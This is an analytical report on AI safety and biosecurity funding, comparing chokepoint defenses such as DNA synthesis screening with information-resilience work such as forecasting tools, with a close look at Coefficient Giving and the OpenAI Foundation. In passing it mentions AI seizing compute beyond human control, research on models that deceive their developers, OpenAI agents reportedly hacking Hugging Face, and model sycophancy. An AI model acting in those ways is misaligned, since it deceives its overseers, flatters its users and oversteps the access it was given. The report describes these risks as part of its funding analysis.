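# How AI Safety and Security Funding Divides Between Chokepoint Defenses and Information Resilience

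## What counts as each kind of defense, and how the money is counted

Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through physical and technical routes or through persuasion. On the physical and technical routes, someone might use AI to design a pathogen or break into the software that runs a power grid, or an AI system might seize enough computing power to act outside human control. On the persuasion route, an AI gains power mainly by convincing, manipulating or recruiting people. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for defenses against both. Much of the money spent against the physical and technical routes goes to chokepoint defenses, which are safeguards at a narrow point that an attacker must pass, such as a company that makes DNA to order or the few factories that can produce advanced chips. Most of the money spent against persuasion goes to information resilience, which is a society's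 ability to form accurate beliefs and resist manipulation. Any claim that one side gets too little depends on which defenses fall under each heading and which sums count as spending.

### A stopped order and a failed deception

Laboratories buy DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Twist Bioscience, an American supplier, checks every double-stranded sequence against organisms whose possession the law restricts, such as smallpox. When it finds a match, it halts the order and contacts the customer. Esvelt's 2024 testimony to the US Senate, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, describes a test in which an MIT team, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped DNA. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), only one company detected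 a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. That request is a chokepoint defense because the buyer must produce the paperwork to get the DNA, and nobody else has to do anything.

Ukraine's response to a fake video in March 2022 is an example of information resilience. Three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky quickly answered with a real one, and few Ukrainians seem to have believed the fake. The fake was crude, so this was an easy test. Still, it failed because the audience had a warning, a quick denial from someone they trusted, and some practice in doubting what they saw, even though no gatekeeper kept the video from them.

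This difference affects how the money is counted. Spending on screening clearly goes to the supplier or whoever writes its software, and you can check the result by placing test orders. Nobody can say which school lesson or newspaper article helped a Ukrainian viewer doubt the video, and most of the people who paid for those lessons and articles were not thinking about deepfakes.

### What the defenses consist of

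Synthesis screening means checking both the customer and the DNA they order. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the industry's main protocol, a human expert then reviews each match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the protocol's history back to 2009. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four sets of guidance from 2024 and found that they agreed on five practices. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, find out whether the buyer will be the one using the DNA, and apply stricter checks to orders that contain a "sequence of concern". For those orders, they should also establish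 that the customer is a legitimate researcher and has a legitimate use for the sequence. Under the division of labor in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate, and governments investigate.

Much of this is still voluntary. Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor who skips the checks may win the order. A US policy of November 5, 2026 partly addresses this complaint. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who takes federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that use screening software verified by NIST, the government's standards agency. The policy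 takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't cover privately funded laboratories.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for treating DNA as a chokepoint. It reports a comparison with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, none of which proved as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals something about the buyer's intent that an order for pipettes does not. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio presents the paper as its own work in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), so the people making this case also fund the remedy. The paper's model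 makes budgets hard to compare. If the share of suppliers that screen orders rises from 10% to 20%, protection barely improves, because an attacker can go to another supplier. Protection rises quickly only after the share reaches 50 or 60%. The same million dollars could therefore buy very little safety or a great deal, depending on how many suppliers already screen.

Cyber hardening makes software and networks harder to break into. It includes finding and repairing flaws, rewriting old code in safer programming languages, proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and protecting trained AI models from theft. It guards a chokepoint when many systems rely on the same code. In December 2021, for instance, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool maintained by a small group of volunteers, exposed a huge number of systems worldwide. Repairing Log4j was the first step in protecting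 all of them.

Compute governance uses AI hardware as a point of control, for example through export rules for advanced chips or requirements to report very large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes its promise to four properties of computing power. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can withhold them, which is much harder with data, algorithms or finished models. Computing power is easy to measure. A small number of companies dominate several steps of chip production. These properties give a government much more leverage over someone who needs a large data center than over someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a modest machine.

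Epistemic security means protecting the processes by which a society produces, shares and checks knowledge. It includes fact-checking, journalism, media literacy lessons, labels that record where an image came from, and tools that help people reason. *Project ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds projects that use AI for defense, such as systems that forecast events, check facts continuously or flag dishonest tactics in a conversation. It also raises a problem that has no real counterpart in DNA screening. People may rely on AI assistants to filter out persuasion, and some will ask for protection from correct views that they dislike, so a tool that protects its users from manipulation could also make them harder to correct.

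Counter-influence work targets organized campaigns to manipulate opinion. Investigators look for accounts that post in coordination, try to identify who runs them, and publish their findings or pass them to a platform or government. A social media company can then delete a whole network at once, which makes this the part of information resilience most like a chokepoint. But the operators can open new accounts, and a chatbot that manipulates one person in a private conversation leaves no public posts to trace.

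### Why two columns are not enough

A great deal of AI safety money fits neither side. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Both can reduce the danger from pathogens, cyberattacks and persuasion at once, as can training researchers to do this work. Some funders also support both kinds of defense from one budget. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform for public grantmaking, describes a German fund, the GTR AI Safety Fund, that supports work on loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, international agreements and AI's gradual effects on social behavior. Any division of that budget between chokepoints and information would be a guess, so this report counts general AI safety spending in a third column. Evaluations of a single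 ability, such as persuasion, also go there, because separating them would mean dividing up the salaries of people who test several abilities. As a result, the information column leaves out a small amount of work on persuasion.

Physical defenses pose a different problem, because plenty of the money spent on them guards no chokepoint. Masks, clean indoor air and vaccines protect people whatever the pathogen and whoever made it. IFP regards vaccines and protective equipment as the long-term solution to engineered pandemics and screening as a way to buy time, since even the COVID-19 vaccine campaign left poor countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Some cybersecurity spending is diffuse too. A hospital that trains its staff to recognize fraudulent email protects only itself. The training also teaches people to resist manipulation, but its purpose is to defend a network.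 All this spending is spread across many people and places, so it resembles media literacy more than DNA screening.

The chokepoint column also includes diffuse protection of this kind because it defends against the physical and technical routes, and spending has to be matched to those routes. Where a funder publishes enough detail to separate spending on masks from spending on screening, the two sums appear separately. The column is therefore a fair measure of spending against pathogens and cyberattacks, but it overestimates spending on chokepoints in the strict sense.

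### The narrow count and the broad count

DNA screening predates worries about AI. Epstein and colleagues trace it to the years around 2002, when scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic material and the anthrax letters were recent. Today the same screening software also protects against novices using a chatbot's help. Should the comparison include money spent on screening for reasons unrelated to AI?

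We count the money in two ways. The narrow count includes only money spent because of AI risk. The broad count includes all spending on the same defenses, whatever the motive. We judge motive by what the funder writes in a grant description, program page or law. If the funder gives no motive, we include the money only in the broad count. The broad count already includes the narrow one, so adding them would count some money twice.

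The narrow count shows how people worried about AI choose to spend their money. The broad count better indicates how well defended a society is, but it includes long-standing budgets, such as those for national cybersecurity programs and public broadcasting. These budgets are so large that small errors in classifying them could outweigh everything an AI safety funder spends.

### Promises, payments and free computing time

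Funders say they "commit", "allocate", "direct", "mobilize" or "recommend" money, but none of these words means that a grantee has received any. For example, Manifund cites a September 2026 report by the trade publication Inside Philanthropy on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Across all its programs, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments, approved grant agreements for more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. It would therefore look about four times as large in a comparison based on announcements as in one based on payments. Each figure needs to be labeled as a commitment, an approved grant or a payment, and compared only with figures of the same kind.

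This report lists computing credits separately from cash. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. That value is the company's own figure and may be well above what the gift costs NVIDIA. The researchers can't pay salaries with the credits, though they may find them just as useful as cash if computing power is what they lack.

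Government money passes through more stages. A president or minister requests a budget, the legislature appropriates some amount, and the agency signs contracts and then pays the money out, sometimes years later. An appropriation is permission to spend, so it is closer to a commitment than to a payment, and a request is weaker still. A new duty may come with no money. For example, the new screening policy makes NIST's tasks "subject to the availability of funding".

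Mandates also create costs that appear in no public budget, because suppliers pay for the screening a government orders. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. Companies seldom publish their total screening costs, so the chokepoint column will be too low wherever defenses rely on mandates. The information column will also be too low where the law requires social media companies to act against manipulation.

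Unless a funder publishes a schedule, the least bad way to annualize a multi-year pledge is to divide it evenly over the stated period. Jan Beckers, the investor who founded the GTR fund, committed €50 million over three to seven years, which is about €17 million a year at the fastest pace and €7 million at the slowest. Manifund records roughly $10 million for 2026. NVIDIA's credits come to $50 million a year.

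Some money can be counted twice. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety, made a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants of its own, totaling $9.15 million by November 2026. The two sums may include some of the same dollars. It is impossible to tell how many, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in all and its grants can't be traced to particular donors. Manifund, which warns of such repeats in its own table, judges that they do not change the overall picture much. This report counts money once, when the original donor gives it, and leaves out regranted money if its origin is traceable. If a donor gives separate sums through two channels, both count. For example, the report includes both Dustin Moskovitz's giving through Coefficient, where he is one of two main funders, and the $29 million he financed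 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant round.

### Four hard cases

A tool that forecasts world events, or helps a government do so, counts as information resilience because it makes people's beliefs more accurate. It enters the narrow count if the funder paid for it because of AI. Some funders classify forecasting differently. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, lists it beside technical safety research and AI governance. There is some reason to do so, since Forethought argues that trusted advice on how likely AI systems are to turn against people would itself lower the risk of a takeover. But by that reasoning, almost anything that improves judgment would count as general AI safety, and the information resilience category would be nearly empty. Keeping forecasting in that category does mean it will include work that does little to stop a manipulation campaign.

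How a deepfake detector is counted depends on who uses it. When a newsroom or an election office uses one, it counts as information resilience, and it usually enters the narrow count because the threat is AI-made forgery. When a bank uses one to stop a cloned voice from emptying an account, it counts as a chokepoint defense. The same is true when a DNA supplier uses one to check customers. Carter and colleagues describe guidance that suggests a video call as one way to verify a customer who orders a sequence of concern, and a convincing fake face would defeat that check. A grant to develop a detector for general use counts as information resilience unless the funder names a security purpose.

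Journalism is information resilience and normally enters only the broad count, since few people who support a local newspaper do so because of AI. A grant for independent reporting on AI companies can also enter the narrow count. Money to spread a particular message about AI falls under general AI safety. For example, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, pays creators to make AI safety content, and its current priorities include what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace". That work may be worthwhile, but it aims to win an argument about AI rather than to help an audience judge arguments in general.

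The last case is a program against Russian disinformation that never mentions AI. It goes in the information column as counter-influence work and enters only the broad count. This holds even if the Russian campaign uses AI to write its posts, because the count depends on the funder's reason for paying. The result looks odd, since investigators can often trace a network of false accounts whether people or machines run them. A funder might reasonably support the same program to protect the public from AI persuasion, and stating that reason in the grant would move the money into the narrow count without changing the investigators' work.

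## Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety

Coefficient Giving pays for work in all three columns, so its budget is the closest example of one funder deciding how to divide money among them. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and older grants appear under that name. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with global health and farm animal welfare. It gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

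The yearly figures for AI and biosecurity come from a September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | more than $150 million by September |

The AI figures are commitments, so a multi-year grant presumably counts in full in the year Coefficient promises it. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

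In a March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise much in 2026, because some teams would concentrate on helping to start new organizations, which takes a lot of staff time for each dollar given. By September, Coefficient Giving expected AI giving to almost triple. Its staff now think that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organizations to be large enough to use the money. Money is no longer the main constraint, and Coefficient reports that it could do more if it had more grantmakers.

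Coefficient's funding for AI safety and biosecurity has grown at about the same pace. AI safety received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025.

### Why the public database shows less

The grants in Coefficient's public database add up to less than the total Coefficient reports. In October 2026, Manifund counted $324.3 million for 2025 in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, Coefficient's main AI fund, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient reports. The gap for 2026 is far larger. The database listed $240.6 million in that fund for the year so far, less than Coefficient committed in August.

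Part of the gap exists because Coefficient often publishes a grant well after making it, then lists it under the date it was made. Three grants that Coefficient has announced, worth at least $240 million together, were still missing from the database, and adding them would double the 2026 total. Coefficient also seems to change the dates or categories of existing entries. The 2025 total for a second fund, which covers several global catastrophic risks, fell from $97 million to $85 million within weeks. Some AI grants may never become public, and Manifund does not know how much they are worth.

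Adding the second fund brings Manifund's total for 2025 to $409 million, more than Coefficient's own figure. The fund probably pays for some work that Coefficient leaves out of its AI heading. Coefficient's figures are therefore a better guide to its yearly totals, and the database is mainly useful for looking up individual grants.

Investments may not appear in either. Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that Coefficient has no financial stake in companies its policy grants could affect. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027. Money that Coefficient invests in a company selling DNA screening software could therefore be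 recorded as a donation to the charity.

### The largest AI grants

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Coefficient also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Both grants belong in the general AI safety column.

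So does the grant to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive their developers. Redwood will get more than $70 million over two years. It had already received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. Its work is also relevant to the cyber route. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, over several days in July 2026.

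Epoch AI, which measures how fast AI is advancing and publishes data and benchmarks, will receive $68 million over three years. This report counts the grant as general AI safety, as it does other evaluation work, because Epoch mostly measures AI systems and the industry that builds them. The grant is harder to classify than others because Coefficient calls Epoch "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI", which sounds like information resilience. The choice has a large effect on the comparison because the grant comes to almost $23 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient planned to spend on its entire call for forecasting and reasoning tools.

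None of these four grants guards a chokepoint or is specifically a defense against persuasion. Outside biology, the obvious chokepoint defenses are compute governance and information security, which includes protecting trained models from theft. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, describes a Coefficient call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline. The call included compute governance, model evaluations and technical standards, but the listing gives no amount for compute. Coefficient's main AI total includes "security", but the September post does not separate it from alignment research and training. Any money for controlling chips or securing model weights therefore has to stay in the general column, which makes the chokepoint column too low by an unknown amount.

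### Masks and clean air come before screening

Biosecurity is easier to examine because Coefficient Giving has published its funding priorities. Its biosecurity *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, lists four. The first is to stop pathogens from spreading through the air, for instance by stockpiling masks for essential workers or developing air filters and disinfectant vapors. The second is technical safeguards and governance, which includes DNA synthesis screening and software that detects attempts to misuse AI models. The other two are policy work and training people for the field.

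DNA screening appears in two of these categories. Under safeguards, Coefficient suggests using AI to find and repair weaknesses in screening software and customer checks. Under policy, it suggests campaigning for enforceable screening laws in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. It also wants people to test whether a well-funded group could get around AI companies' safeguards by manipulating a model into helping or by passing identity checks. The identity checks are also a chokepoint, since an attacker has to pass them to use the model.

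Coefficient puts detection outside its core priorities, including metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light and adaptable vaccines or drugs are also outside the core, and Coefficient warns applicants that it is much less likely to fund them. Berger's letter gives these approaches more prominence. Its plan against engineered pandemics has four pillars: protective equipment, buildings that resist the spread of disease, detection that works for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. The call may describe only what Coefficient wants from outside applicants, while its staff arrange detection projects themselves.

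The four pillars do not include screening or any other chokepoint defense. That makes sense for a funder worried about worst cases such as mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and human immune systems might fail to recognize them. Coefficient wants protection that would still work if such an organism were everywhere in the environment.

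Coefficient does not publish a split of the $150 million between these categories, so there is no reliable figure for screening. The whole sum belongs on the physical side of the comparison, but it should not be treated as spending on chokepoints. Coefficient opens the 2026 call with the combined progress of AI and biotechnology, and some of the projects it suggests deal directly with AI. Others, such as work on mirror bacteria, would be worth funding without AI. The broad count therefore includes the full $150 million, while the narrow count includes only an unknown part of it.

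### What the screening bodies receive

Organizations that build screening tools seem to have modest budgets. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, develops the Common Mechanism, free software that DNA suppliers can use to check orders. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* describes this as IBBIS's first major project. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, appears to have been IBBIS's first large donor. The reference site Longterm Wiki lists a $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge and a staff of about ten. The grant is plausible, but the site is machine-written, so its entry is weak evidence.

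Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient recommended $890,000 over three years to the MIT Media Lab for earlier research on screening DNA orders securely, with partners at Aarhus University, Northeastern University and the Weizmann Institute. Secure screening is harder than matching sequences against a list because a customer may not want to reveal a confidential design, and a public list of dangerous sequences could itself help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening service, was designed to address this problem, but the grant description does not name it, so the $890,000 cannot count as SecureDNA's funding. The description does not mention AI either, so the narrow count excludes the grant.

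A larger grant went to SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops technology and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024. SecureBio can spend the money on any of its work, so only some of it may have gone to screening. Even if all of it did, the MIT and SecureBio grants would total about $1.6 million a year.

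These are individual grants, and Coefficient may have made others since it began to scale up. The sums still look small given IFP's claim that DNA synthesis is the most promising place to intervene. But screening doesn't need much philanthropic money to operate, because a small team can maintain software that many suppliers use, and the suppliers pay the staff who review suspicious orders.

### The call for forecasting and reasoning tools

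On the information side, Coefficient's main program was a call for proposals titled "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning". According to the *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient's forecasting team planned to give a total of $8 million to $10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years.

The forecasting half concerned systems that estimate the probability of future events. A good forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen, and events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Coefficient wanted forecasts that could change a decision. For instance, a forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to a legislator than a slightly better estimate of who will win an election. Coefficient was also interested in tools that break a vague question into measurable parts, or explain the reasoning behind a forecast to an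 official who has to act on it.

The sound reasoning half was closer to a defense against manipulation. Coefficient wanted tests of whether an AI model can spot misleading claims in texts written to deceive. It also asked for tests of sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users) and of whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. It suggested measuring whether people are better informed after talking to a model. The tools it had in mind included programs that point out errors in an argument, fact-checkers, and "fact tracers", which follow a claim back through its sources to its origin.

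Coefficient argued that companies would fix some of these problems without help. A lawyer will stop paying for an assistant that invents court cases, so developers have a reason to reduce such errors. But many users like being told they are right, and a mildly sycophantic model may sell better than an honest one. Philanthropy could pay for measurements that the market doesn't reward, and publishing the results might push developers to compete on them.

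The entire $8 million to $10 million can go in the information column. Forecasting counts as information resilience under the rule in the previous section, and the reasoning tools fit more easily. Evaluations normally go in the general column, but this money came from a dedicated call, so there are no salaries to divide. The money also enters the narrow count, because Coefficient was responding to the growing use of AI in important decisions and was thinking particularly of catastrophic risks.

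Even so, the call was a limited defense against persuasion. Coefficient mainly hoped to help people who make high-stakes decisions, such as legislators, senior officials and executives at AI companies. It did not ask for investigations of influence operations or for media literacy programs. It was also less sure of its ideas about sound reasoning than of its ideas about forecasting, and expected to fund more forecasting projects. Less than half of the money may have been meant for the work most relevant to countering manipulation.

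### The Forecasting Fund closes

Applications closed on schedule in early February 2026. On February 25, Coefficient announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which ran the call. It said it would still review the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than planned. The fund ended on March 30. In its closing notice, Coefficient said it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either announcement.

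Staff time is one possible reason. At the planned grant sizes, spending $8 million to $10 million would have taken 8 to 100 grants, and someone had to investigate each one. The Resolution grant alone was at least 16 times that total. If Coefficient is limited more by staff time than by money, a program of small grants in an uncertain field is an obvious candidate to cut. That limit would be a problem for information resilience more generally, because a young field has few organizations that can make use of $20 million.

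When Smith asked about criticism that Coefficient doesn't invest in American democracy, a related cause, Berger replied that it does spend on the United States but that democracy is "not as neglected" as other causes. The same argument might apply to newspapers and public broadcasting, which have many other sources of support. It applies less well to tools that correct sycophantic AI models, because Coefficient had argued that the market would neglect them.

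A more basic objection to forecasting grants comes from a former top-ranked user of the prediction platform Manifold, who argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the field has had its chance to prove its worth. The critic estimates that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Similar sums spent on other causes have produced results such as moving hens out of cages and preventing deaths from malaria. The critic sees no comparable record of forecasting improving decisions, and suspects that donors like it partly because it is fun and has become part of their culture. If forecasts were useful, the critic adds, people would pay for answers to important questions, and less of the money would go to building more platforms.

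In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner also complains that tens of millions of dollars went to research and platforms, while a project that delivered forecasts to decision-makers had to fight to continue. The practitioner adds that organizations that champion forecasting often don't use it for their own decisions. This complaint could justify spending the money differently, whereas the first critic wants to stop spending it.

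The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, a major recipient of this money, replied to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that forecasts had informed some very important decisions. Confidentiality prevents the institute from publishing much of the evidence, the chief executive wrote, but it has shown the details to its funders. The reply's second argument was that beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive already influence careers and large amounts of spending, so making them more accurate is worth a small fraction of that spending. The chief executive also thinks forecasting research should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are just as hard to trace, but admits to real uncertainty about whether the work will prove valuable enough.

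The confidential evidence can't persuade anyone who hasn't seen it, and the chief executive has an obvious interest in the outcome. But the critic's test is too demanding for information resilience, since media literacy lessons would fail it too. A funder that accepts only benefits it can count will tend to prefer screening to reasoning tools, even where the two are equally valuable.

Another commenter pointed out that the institute's defense relied almost entirely on AI, so forecasting research should compete with other AI safety work for money, which is a tougher standard. The chief executive broadly agreed with the comparison and gave examples of what such research could do for AI policy, including estimating how well DNA synthesis screening reduces biological risk. Coefficient's new arrangement is consistent with this view, since forecasting projects now have to compete inside funds such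 as Navigating Transformative AI.

### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind, Coefficient's newest program, could in principle pay for defenses against persuasion. It launched on September 9, 2026, and invites people to found AI safety organizations. Manifund lists funding from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organization ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares what AI needs with the institutions that make other industries safer, such as aviation certifiers, medical regulators and financial auditors. Most of these inspect companies or products. The description doesn't mention persuasion or public reasoning, but Coefficient keeps its list of wanted initiatives separately, so the omission doesn't show whether it would welcome such a project. According to Manifund, Coefficient does filter out proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risks.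 Anyone proposing a fact-checking service would therefore have to explain how it could help prevent a catastrophe.

### The ratio of biosecurity to reasoning tools

By September 2026, Coefficient had given 15 to 19 times as much to biosecurity that year as it had planned to spend on the forecasting and reasoning call. The ratio to actual spending on the call is probably higher, because Coefficient expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. If at most half of the planned money was for sound reasoning, biosecurity received at least 30 times that share.

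Coefficient also funded forecasting outside the call. By an outside tally, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, about a quarter of what biosecurity received that year. Counting forecasting grants from other funds would also lower the 2026 ratio, but Coefficient hasn't published a total for them, so the exact size of the imbalance is unclear. It has probably grown since 2025, because biosecurity spending more than doubled while the reasoning program lost its own fund.

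The 15-to-1 figure compares reasoning tools with everything Coefficient funds against pathogens, including a great deal of protective equipment. A comparison with screening alone could show more money going to reasoning tools. The MIT and SecureBio grants come to at most $1.6 million a year, while the reasoning call would have paid out $4 million to $5 million a year even if every project had lasted two years. Coefficient may since have put far more into screening as its biosecurity budget grew.

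## The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has enough assets to outspend Coefficient Giving many times over, but it has published far less about its AI safety grants. In June 2026, it announced that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. The program covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. It has no area for protecting public debate from manipulation, although a separate fund for community groups pays for some journalism and AI literacy.

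### Where the money comes from

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit then almost stopped giving money away. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In October 2025, under an agreement with regulators, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the subsidiary.

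The restructuring made the foundation very rich on paper. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times finding from a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

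The foundation will presumably have to sell OpenAI shares to give away billions, so its budget depends on what investors will pay for them. Coefficient normally gives away its shares in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest, but the OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same because its stake in OpenAI is its endowment. Inside Philanthropy reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, which worries AI watchdog groups.

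### Pledges, plans and payments

The foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for health research and AI resilience, but it has not said how much each will get. In December 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. Six months later, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience program, promised it only "in the years ahead" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The pledge would come to $2.5 billion a year if spread over ten years, more than Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026, but $500 million a year if spread over fifty. Any annual figure would be a guess, so the yearly comparison has to leave the pledge out.

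In March 2026, Bret Taylor, the chair of the foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in health, jobs, community programs and AI resilience. That sum includes early spending toward the $25 billion, so adding the two would count some money twice.

Most of the money the foundation has announced for particular programs is for health and the economy. The figures for jobs, Alzheimer's disease and resilience come from Inside Philanthropy. The figure for health data comes from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), and those for the two community funds come from *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

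| Program | Amount announced | Relevance to this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million | None |
| AI resilience | more than $130 million | Pathogens, cyberattacks and general AI safety |
| Public Data for Health | more than $125 million | None |
| AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | None |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | Some journalism and AI literacy |
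| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | Some journalism |

AI resilience accounts for less than a fifth of these sums. The table leaves out a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) to improve city services, because some of that money may be Rockefeller's.

The September totals of about $750 million approved and $200 million paid are out of date. 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a December brief on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion and paid out hundreds of millions over the previous eight months. It therefore seems to have reached Taylor's target about four months early if approvals count, but not if only payments do. The brief does not divide either sum by program, so it is unclear how much resilience money the foundation has paid out.

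Manifund's best guess is that the foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, almost twice the amount announced in June. No published list of grants supports this estimate.

### The four areas of the resilience program

Zaremba argues for the program by comparing AI to older technologies. Electricity caused fires and electrocutions in American cities in the 1880s, and people made it safe with insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national code. Zaremba thinks AI needs a similar set of protections, but within years rather than decades. OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which Zaremba now considers only one part of the problem. The foundation chose its four areas because it sees large near-term risks there and a chance to make a difference immediately.

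In biology, the foundation worries that AI could help malicious people design harmful pathogens. Because AI could contribute to many threats, the foundation gives priority to defenses that work against any pathogen. It wants to fund early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures. It also wants to make dangerous expertise, equipment and materials harder to obtain. That could include DNA synthesis screening, though Zaremba doesn't mention it. Screening fits the foundation's priority only in part, because customer checks work whatever the order contains, but software that compares sequences with known pathogens may miss a new one. Like Coefficient, the foundation seems to put much of its emphasis on diffuse protection.

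Taylor's list in March did not include cybersecurity. The foundation had added it by June, reasoning that AI can now assist or automate work that once took specialized teams, for attackers as well as defenders. Large companies can pay for their own protection, so the foundation plans to concentrate on important organizations with less money, and to prepare for new security problems that more advanced AI will bring. Repairing software that many organizations share would guard a chokepoint, but helping organizations one at a time does not. The foundation may be interested in shared software, because in September it was advertising for a program director in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. It has since removed the advertisement. The OpenAI company runs *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion program of subsidized cyber tools, training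 and support that is separate from the foundation's grants.

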